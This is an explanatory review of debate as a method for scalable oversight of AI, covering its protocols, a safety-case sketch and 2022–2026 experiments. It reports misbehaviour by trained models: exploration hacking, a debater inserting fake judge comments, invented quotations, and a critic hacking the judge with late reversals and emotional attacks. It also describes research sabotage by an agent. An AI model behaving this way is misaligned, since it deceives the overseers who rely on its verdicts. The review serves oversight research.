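The protocol therefore needs to assume stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims do not overturn the main claim. An argument from several independent pieces of evidence can be stable, but a long proof in which every step has to hold is not. If three independent pieces of evidence each have a 90% chance of being right, the majority is right about 97% of the time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that stable arguments exist whenever the claims that people judge at the end have enough independent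 evidence behind them. Real questions may not have such evidence. For instance, three studies of the same dataset may share the same mistake.

Without stability, a debater still gains nothing by lying, but an honest debater may be unable to establish the truth. In complexity-theory terms, the protocol keeps soundness (a false claim can be defeated) but may lose completeness (a true claim can be defended). Barnes and Christiano wanted to tell long honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and this protocol may reward neither, so a good part of the original problem remains. In a discussion of the protocol, Irving listed two further requirements: the argument must be compact, and Alice must know how to answer the claims in it correctly.

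*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob either shows that her conclusion depends too delicately on the subclaims, in which case she loses, or picks a subclaim to debate further.

Suppose Alice's claim is true if most of the published papers in a field support it, and she says that two-thirds do. If the claim is false, at most half support it, so at least a quarter of the papers she counted in favour don't. Bob therefore has at least a one-in-four chance of catching her by checking one of the papers she counted, chosen at random. If she had said that 50 papers out of 99 support it, a single bad paper could reverse the result and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it, so he can reject that argument as too sensitive to small errors.

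If each claim splits into 99 subclaims and the debate goes three levels deep, there are 970,299 claims at the bottom level. With a one-in-four chance at every level, one debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie, and 300 debates have a more than 99% chance.

The new protocol also has stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate, which protects against lies only on average over many questions and in which Bob's winning strategy depends on how Alice plays. Under the new protocol, honesty is each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the opponent does. The same paper proves that no protocol can do substantially better while treating human judgement as a black box. To handle less stable arguments, researchers will have to make assumptions about how people judge.

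### A trial with small language models

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models on prover-estimator debate, using multiple-choice questions about long passages. The prover and estimator were copies of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and larger commercial models stood in for the human judge. The estimator learned from the judge's verdicts on subclaims after every round of training, and the prover was updated by reinforcement learning every fifth round.

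Neither the estimator nor the prover improved much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. Models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better, although the 8-billion-parameter run took four days to complete 120 rounds. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave nearly every claim a probability close to 50%.

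Guan and Hou conclude that good incentives at equilibrium do not guarantee that models can learn to reach that equilibrium. Their results fit this conclusion but are weak evidence for it. They report in the abstract that the models learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses, but by their own measurements the prover barely changed from its starting point. A model that cannot break a claim into relevant parts is not yet really playing the game. Guan and Hou also used shallow debates and did not test obfuscated arguments, and they acknowledge that their results do not refute the protocol.

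The trial does show that the theory assumes a lot. The estimator did not learn to give reliable probabilities, even with direct feedback on individual subclaims, which is more help than the protocol provides. Irving has complained more broadly that the experiments that followed the 2020 work were too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments.

### A safety case for an AI research agent

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. At the UK AI Security Institute, Hilton, Buhl and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outlined one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The danger they consider is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results. Their argument rests on four claims:

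1. Training has made the agent good at the debate game.
2. An agent that is good at the game is mostly honest.
3. The agent will not become much less honest during deployment.
4. The setting in which it works can tolerate some errors.

The protocols above are meant to support the safety case's inference from a system debating well to it being honest. That inference requires human judgements that are good enough to train on and a solution to the problem of obfuscated arguments. If research questions turn out to have stable arguments, that would solve part of this problem.

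Showing that an agent is good at debate is hard, because a high win rate against a copy of itself is weak evidence. Suppose Alice has learned to make a certain kind of false claim, and Bob never challenges it. Bob would win if he challenged it, so their strategies are not an equilibrium of the full game. But reinforcement learning only strengthens behaviour that the model tries. If Bob has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing the right challenge, a million debates will almost certainly pass without one. Training then settles on a dishonest pair of strategies that looks like an equilibrium because neither debater ever tries a move that would do better.

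A capable model might also cause this on purpose, by not exposing certain lies in either role so that training doesn't remove them. Researchers call this exploration hacking. Because the reward is zero-sum, a debater gains by exposing its opponent's lies, but training can reinforce this only if it sometimes happens.

Hilton and colleagues therefore require exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that training has tried enough alternatives to find the strategies that matter. The protocols don't provide this evidence, because they leave open whether training will find the honest debater's winning strategy, a question Lechner and colleagues raised.

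Continued training during deployment is meant to keep the agent honest as its work changes. A research agent will meet questions unlike those it trained on, and may behave differently on them. If debates continue on its real tasks, and people still judge some of them, training can correct new kinds of dishonesty after they appear. Training cannot undo the first few errors, so the safety case also requires a setting where a few errors do no serious harm.

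Much research can tolerate occasional errors, because colleagues can repeat an experiment and one false result seldom decides a whole programme. But an agent that is honest 99% of the time still gives 100 dishonest answers in 10,000, and the harm depends heavily on which questions those are. If they all concern whether the next model is safe to release, the 99% average is not very reassuring. The safety case sketch does not cover uses in which a single wrong answer could be catastrophic.

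Honesty may not be enough even where the four claims hold. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) argue in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can win with accurate claims and still pursue other aims by choosing which claims to present and how to frame them.

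## Experiments on whether debate helps a weaker judge, 2022 to 2026

The protocols and the safety case depend on debate helping the judge reach better verdicts. Since 2022, researchers have been testing whether it does, first with people in every role and then with language models.

### A story the judge cannot read

Most of the early experiments used QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about short stories. The researchers kept two answers to each question, one right and one wrong, and assigned a debater to argue for each. Both debaters could read the story, but the judge couldn't. The debaters could quote from the story, and software confirmed that the quotations were genuine.

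*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) gives an example in which the judge has to decide from quoted fragments why a family is travelling together. One debater says the family wants to colonise new planets, and quotes a character who looks forward to having many children there. The other says the family is travelling to make money, and quotes the grandfather on his hundred million dollars.

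Researchers compare how accurately judges answer after a debate with how accurately they answer alone or after consultancy. In consultancy, a single adviser argues unopposed for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time. Consultancy represents a bad case of ordinary training on human feedback, in which a system has learned to defend any answer and the person rating it cannot tell which answers are right.

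Hiding the story from the judge is a convenient way to make the judge weaker than the debaters, but it imperfectly represents a difference in ability. Seeing the decisive sentence of a story may tell the judge everything that matters, while seeing one line of a proof helps much less if the judge can't follow the proof. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) argued in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that experiments should therefore also cover gaps in skills such as mathematics and logical reasoning, because these are likely to separate people from more capable systems.

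### Human debaters at New York University

Alicia Parrish and colleagues ran the first two of these studies in 2022, with people as debaters and judges. Each debater made one argument in the first study and two in the second. Neither format made the judges significantly more accurate.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) got a better result in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Their judges answered correctly 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. They attributed the difference from the earlier studies to longer, more flexible debates in which the judge could question the debaters and decide when to stop. The judge then gave a probability for each answer. They also hid the story completely, whereas Parrish's judges had some access to it. Because several things changed at once, the two sets of studies don't show which change mattered most.

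*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many of the errors in the human consultancies arose because the consultant withheld the relevant evidence from the judge. In a debate, an opponent who has read the story can quote the missing passage. But this takes skill, and debate stopped helping when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

### Language models debate each other

By 2024, models could debate well enough to help weaker judges. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found that debate raised the accuracy of model judges from 48%, about the same as guessing, to 76%, and that of human judges from 60% to 88%. When the researchers made the debaters more persuasive without telling them which answers were right, the judges became more accurate.

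Arnesen and colleagues had two reservations about these results. The link between persuasiveness and accuracy was unclear among the strongest debaters, and the judge in the consultancy comparison agreed with the most persuasive consultants more than 90% of the time. Since consultants argue for the wrong answer half the time, such a judge can be right at most 60% of the time. Part of debate's lead over consultancy therefore came from the judge agreeing too readily with consultants.

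Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about stories and images. Gemini Pro 1.5 debated before judges that were equally capable or weaker. Debate beat consultancy on every task. Judges also did better with debate than alone when the debaters had a text that the judges lacked, but not when the judges could read the text too. On tasks without hidden text, debate gave weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone.

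They also let the adviser choose which answer to defend. In consultancy, the judge was just as likely to believe the adviser when the choice was wrong as when it was right. When an opponent argued back, the judge rejected wrong choices much more often, but also accepted slightly fewer right ones. Training a system through consultancy could therefore reinforce its existing mistakes, and debate reduces that risk.

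Arnesen and colleagues then trained debaters through self-play. The debater was a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, and the judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that they had trained on human verdicts. The debater produced two versions of each speech, and training favoured the one that left the judge more confident in the debater's side. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points during training. Training consultants to persuade the same judge gave no such gain.

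They also varied what the judge saw, to find out why debate helped:

| Format | What the judge sees | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | Arguments for one answer | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Arguments for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Arguments for both answers together, by advisers who cannot see each other's | 75% |
| Debate | Arguments for both answers, by debaters who can reply | 77% |

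Most of the 9-point gap between single consultancy and debate comes from the judge hearing the case for both answers. Replies add at most 2 points, and judges were as accurate after one-turn debates, in which nobody could reply, as after longer ones. This is a problem for the 2018 proposal, which relied on debaters refuting each other's lies.

### Most of the benefit comes from the first critique

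In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model, the proposer, solves a problem, and a critic says whether it agrees with the solution and why. The two can then exchange further arguments. A weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. There is no hidden text, and the judge can see the problem and the solution throughout. In the consultancy version, the proposer defends its own solution without a critic.

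The experiments covered five pairings of debater and judge on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract grid puzzles. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. Compared with consultancy, debate raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. In the three pairings that improved, the judge approved fewer wrong solutions than under consultancy but rejected about as many correct ones.

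Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. The judge's own ability to solve the problems did not predict the result. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the grid puzzles, yet debate raised its score by 14 points. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of the programming problems but gained nothing from debate, because it was summarising the critic instead of checking the work. Among the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed, it had worked through the solution itself in 67–82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one.

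In a June 2026 update, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the same researchers added mathematics and described this difference as a capability threshold, above which judges verify arguments and below which they mostly summarise them. The threshold depends on the subject. This description is useful, but it is based on only a few pairings, each with a debater and judge from the same model family.

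The update reports five successes in eight pairings, but one of the successes is doubtful. On mathematics, the gpt-oss judge scored 0.746 after a debate and 0.682 after a full consultancy. It scored 0.750 when it saw only the solution, so debate seems only to have avoided the harm done by the consultant's extra speeches.

The critic's first message provided nearly all of the benefit in the successful pairings. Later speeches rarely changed the verdict, so a single critique would get the same result with less effort.

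Julian Michael, who had led the 2023 study at New York University, objected that this was not really debate, because the critic was free to agree with the proposer. Elasky and colleagues accepted that their game was not adversarial, but said they chose it to make the comparison with consultancy fair, since neither side has to defend an answer it thinks is wrong. However, the game does not test the case that matters most for safety, in which a capable model tries to mislead the judge. The judges in these experiments did much worse when the critic was wrong, although those questions may also have been harder. Michael also suspected that macro-F1 overstated debate's benefit, but ordinary accuracy rose too, by 2.5 to 10.9 points across the five successful pairings.

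### Training a stronger model against a weaker judge

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model on the judge's verdicts, which Elasky and colleagues did not do. They used competition-style mathematics problems. Alice writes a solution, Bob argues that it is wrong, and a weaker model judges the solution eight times. Alice's reward is the share of verdicts in her favour, and Bob's is the remaining share. A single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class learned to play both roles well, unlike the small models in the trial of prover-estimator debate. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

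When Alice trained without Bob, she learned to fool the judge, and her rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell. Less than a third of the way through training, she was inserting fake comments from the judge or Bob in about 90% of her solutions. When she trained with Bob, she did not develop these tricks, and her accuracy stayed close to its peak.

Peak accuracy was only slightly higher with Bob, at 74.7%, than without Bob, at 72.6%. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%. The stability is more important than the higher peak because, on questions without an answer key, nobody would know when accuracy had started to fall and so when to stop training.

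The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its responses to under 50 words. Bob began to bluff, inventing quotations from Alice's solution. Letting Alice reply restored her accuracy nearly to its level with the normal judge. Replies had not helped in Elasky's experiments, but the critic there was not rewarded for exaggerating. Replies may help mainly when a debater has learned to make claims that need correcting.

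It is less clear whether the critic needs training. In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training by generating many solutions and selecting the ones the judge preferred. On programming problems, this made the selected solutions less accurate because the judge preferred convincing mistakes. Adding a critic fixed this, but selecting the most effective critiques gave no significant further gain. The main experiment had only 28 questions, so it could have missed a small effect.

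In preliminary runs at Google DeepMind, by contrast, debate with a fixed critic did no better than training without a critic. The two results may be compatible. Reinforcement learning can teach a model a trick that works on every question, which selecting among solutions to one question cannot do. A fixed critic never learns to expose such a trick, but one trained alongside Alice might.

### When persuasion favours the truth

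When two debaters defend opposite answers, both can use a trick that works equally well for true and false claims, such as sounding confident. Neither gains an advantage from it, so the evidence is more likely to decide the debate. A consultant has no opponent who can offset the trick by using it too.

Arnesen's results fit this explanation. As the debaters trained, they quoted 96% more words from the story. The consultants became repetitive, and by the end of training 98% of the quoted material in their second speeches had already appeared in their first. The debaters that did best with the training judge also did best with a different, untrained judge (correlation 0.98). The correlation for consultants was 0.51, so the consultants had partly learned what worked on the training judge.

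This balance disappears when a proposer always defends a solution and a critic always attacks it. Anything that makes good work look bad then helps only the critic. In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained models this way on mathematics problems. The critic learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotional language. In the longer version of the game, it agreed with the proposer at first, then called the solution wrong in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer answer. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

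The proposer's accuracy kept rising anyway. The proposer can learn from an unfair judge if the judge is still somewhat more likely to accept a good solution than a bad one. Wells and colleagues reported one random seed, so the experiment needs repeating. Even if the result holds, it would give little reason to rely on the judge's verdicts.

Bob had the same advantage in Google DeepMind's experiments. Without a word limit, his critiques grew much longer and he won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they could stop him from explaining a subtle mistake. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think that without such restrictions, debate training will probably teach models to exploit the judge. They also tried rewarding Bob for convincing the judge of the truth, whichever side that favoured. He learned to do this only slowly,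 although a separate test showed the model could learn to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.

Verified quotations limit what a dishonest debater can invent, but many subjects have no equivalent check. *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025) describes debates about images that the judge cannot see, and warns that a model can mislead the judge by eloquently describing things that aren't in the image.

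Judges' own beliefs are another obstacle, as Irving and colleagues feared in 2018. Salman Rahman and colleagues tested this in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), with people who held either mainstream or sceptical views about Covid-19 and climate change. Debate led to more accurate judgements than consultancy, which suggests that it can correct some false beliefs. But sceptics, who had more need of correction, gained less from it than people with mainstream views.

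In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) ran debates on questions about common misconceptions and found that judges with greater general capability were harder to mislead. This is encouraging if each generation of models can judge the next, but it does not help a human judge whose abilities stay the same.

Another approach is to stop rewarding persuasion. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, asked two models to find the point on which they disagreed and let either one change its mind. Judges answered 62.1% of very hard questions correctly, compared with 49.2% after a standard debate. But the method assumes that the models generally follow instructions and reason reliably, so it does not resolve the worry, raised in 2018, that two cooperating systems could agree on a lie.

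### Standards of success and use in practice

Whether a result counts as a success depends on the standard. The 84% accuracy at New York University was a clear improvement on consultancy, but it fell short of OpenAI's 90% target. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues wanted debate to beat the judge answering alone by a wide margin, and ideally to match a judge who could read the hidden text, but their results met neither standard.

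Measuring improvement makes sense if the judge's errors are random, because training averages over many verdicts. But OpenAI's team set its 90% target because training might steer a system toward the judge's remaining errors, as happened when Alice trained without Bob. A judge's accuracy before training is a poor predictor of whether this will happen, so even meeting the target might not be enough.

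Wells et al. and Arcadia Alignment therefore look mainly at whether the proposer's answers become more accurate under pressure to win. This measure is closer to the purpose of debate, since users would usually see only the answer. Measuring accuracy still requires an answer key, and so far researchers have mostly used mathematics, programming and puzzles. A model that learns to solve these correctly may not be honest about a research plan or a policy question that nobody can check.

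Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield wrote in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) that there was no documented case of a frontier AI company using such oversight protocols in production. The Google DeepMind experiments come closest among the published work, but they were research on problems with known answers. Debate took more training steps to reach its best accuracy than training without a critic, partly because only half of each batch taught the model to write better solutions. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues next want to try debate on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically.
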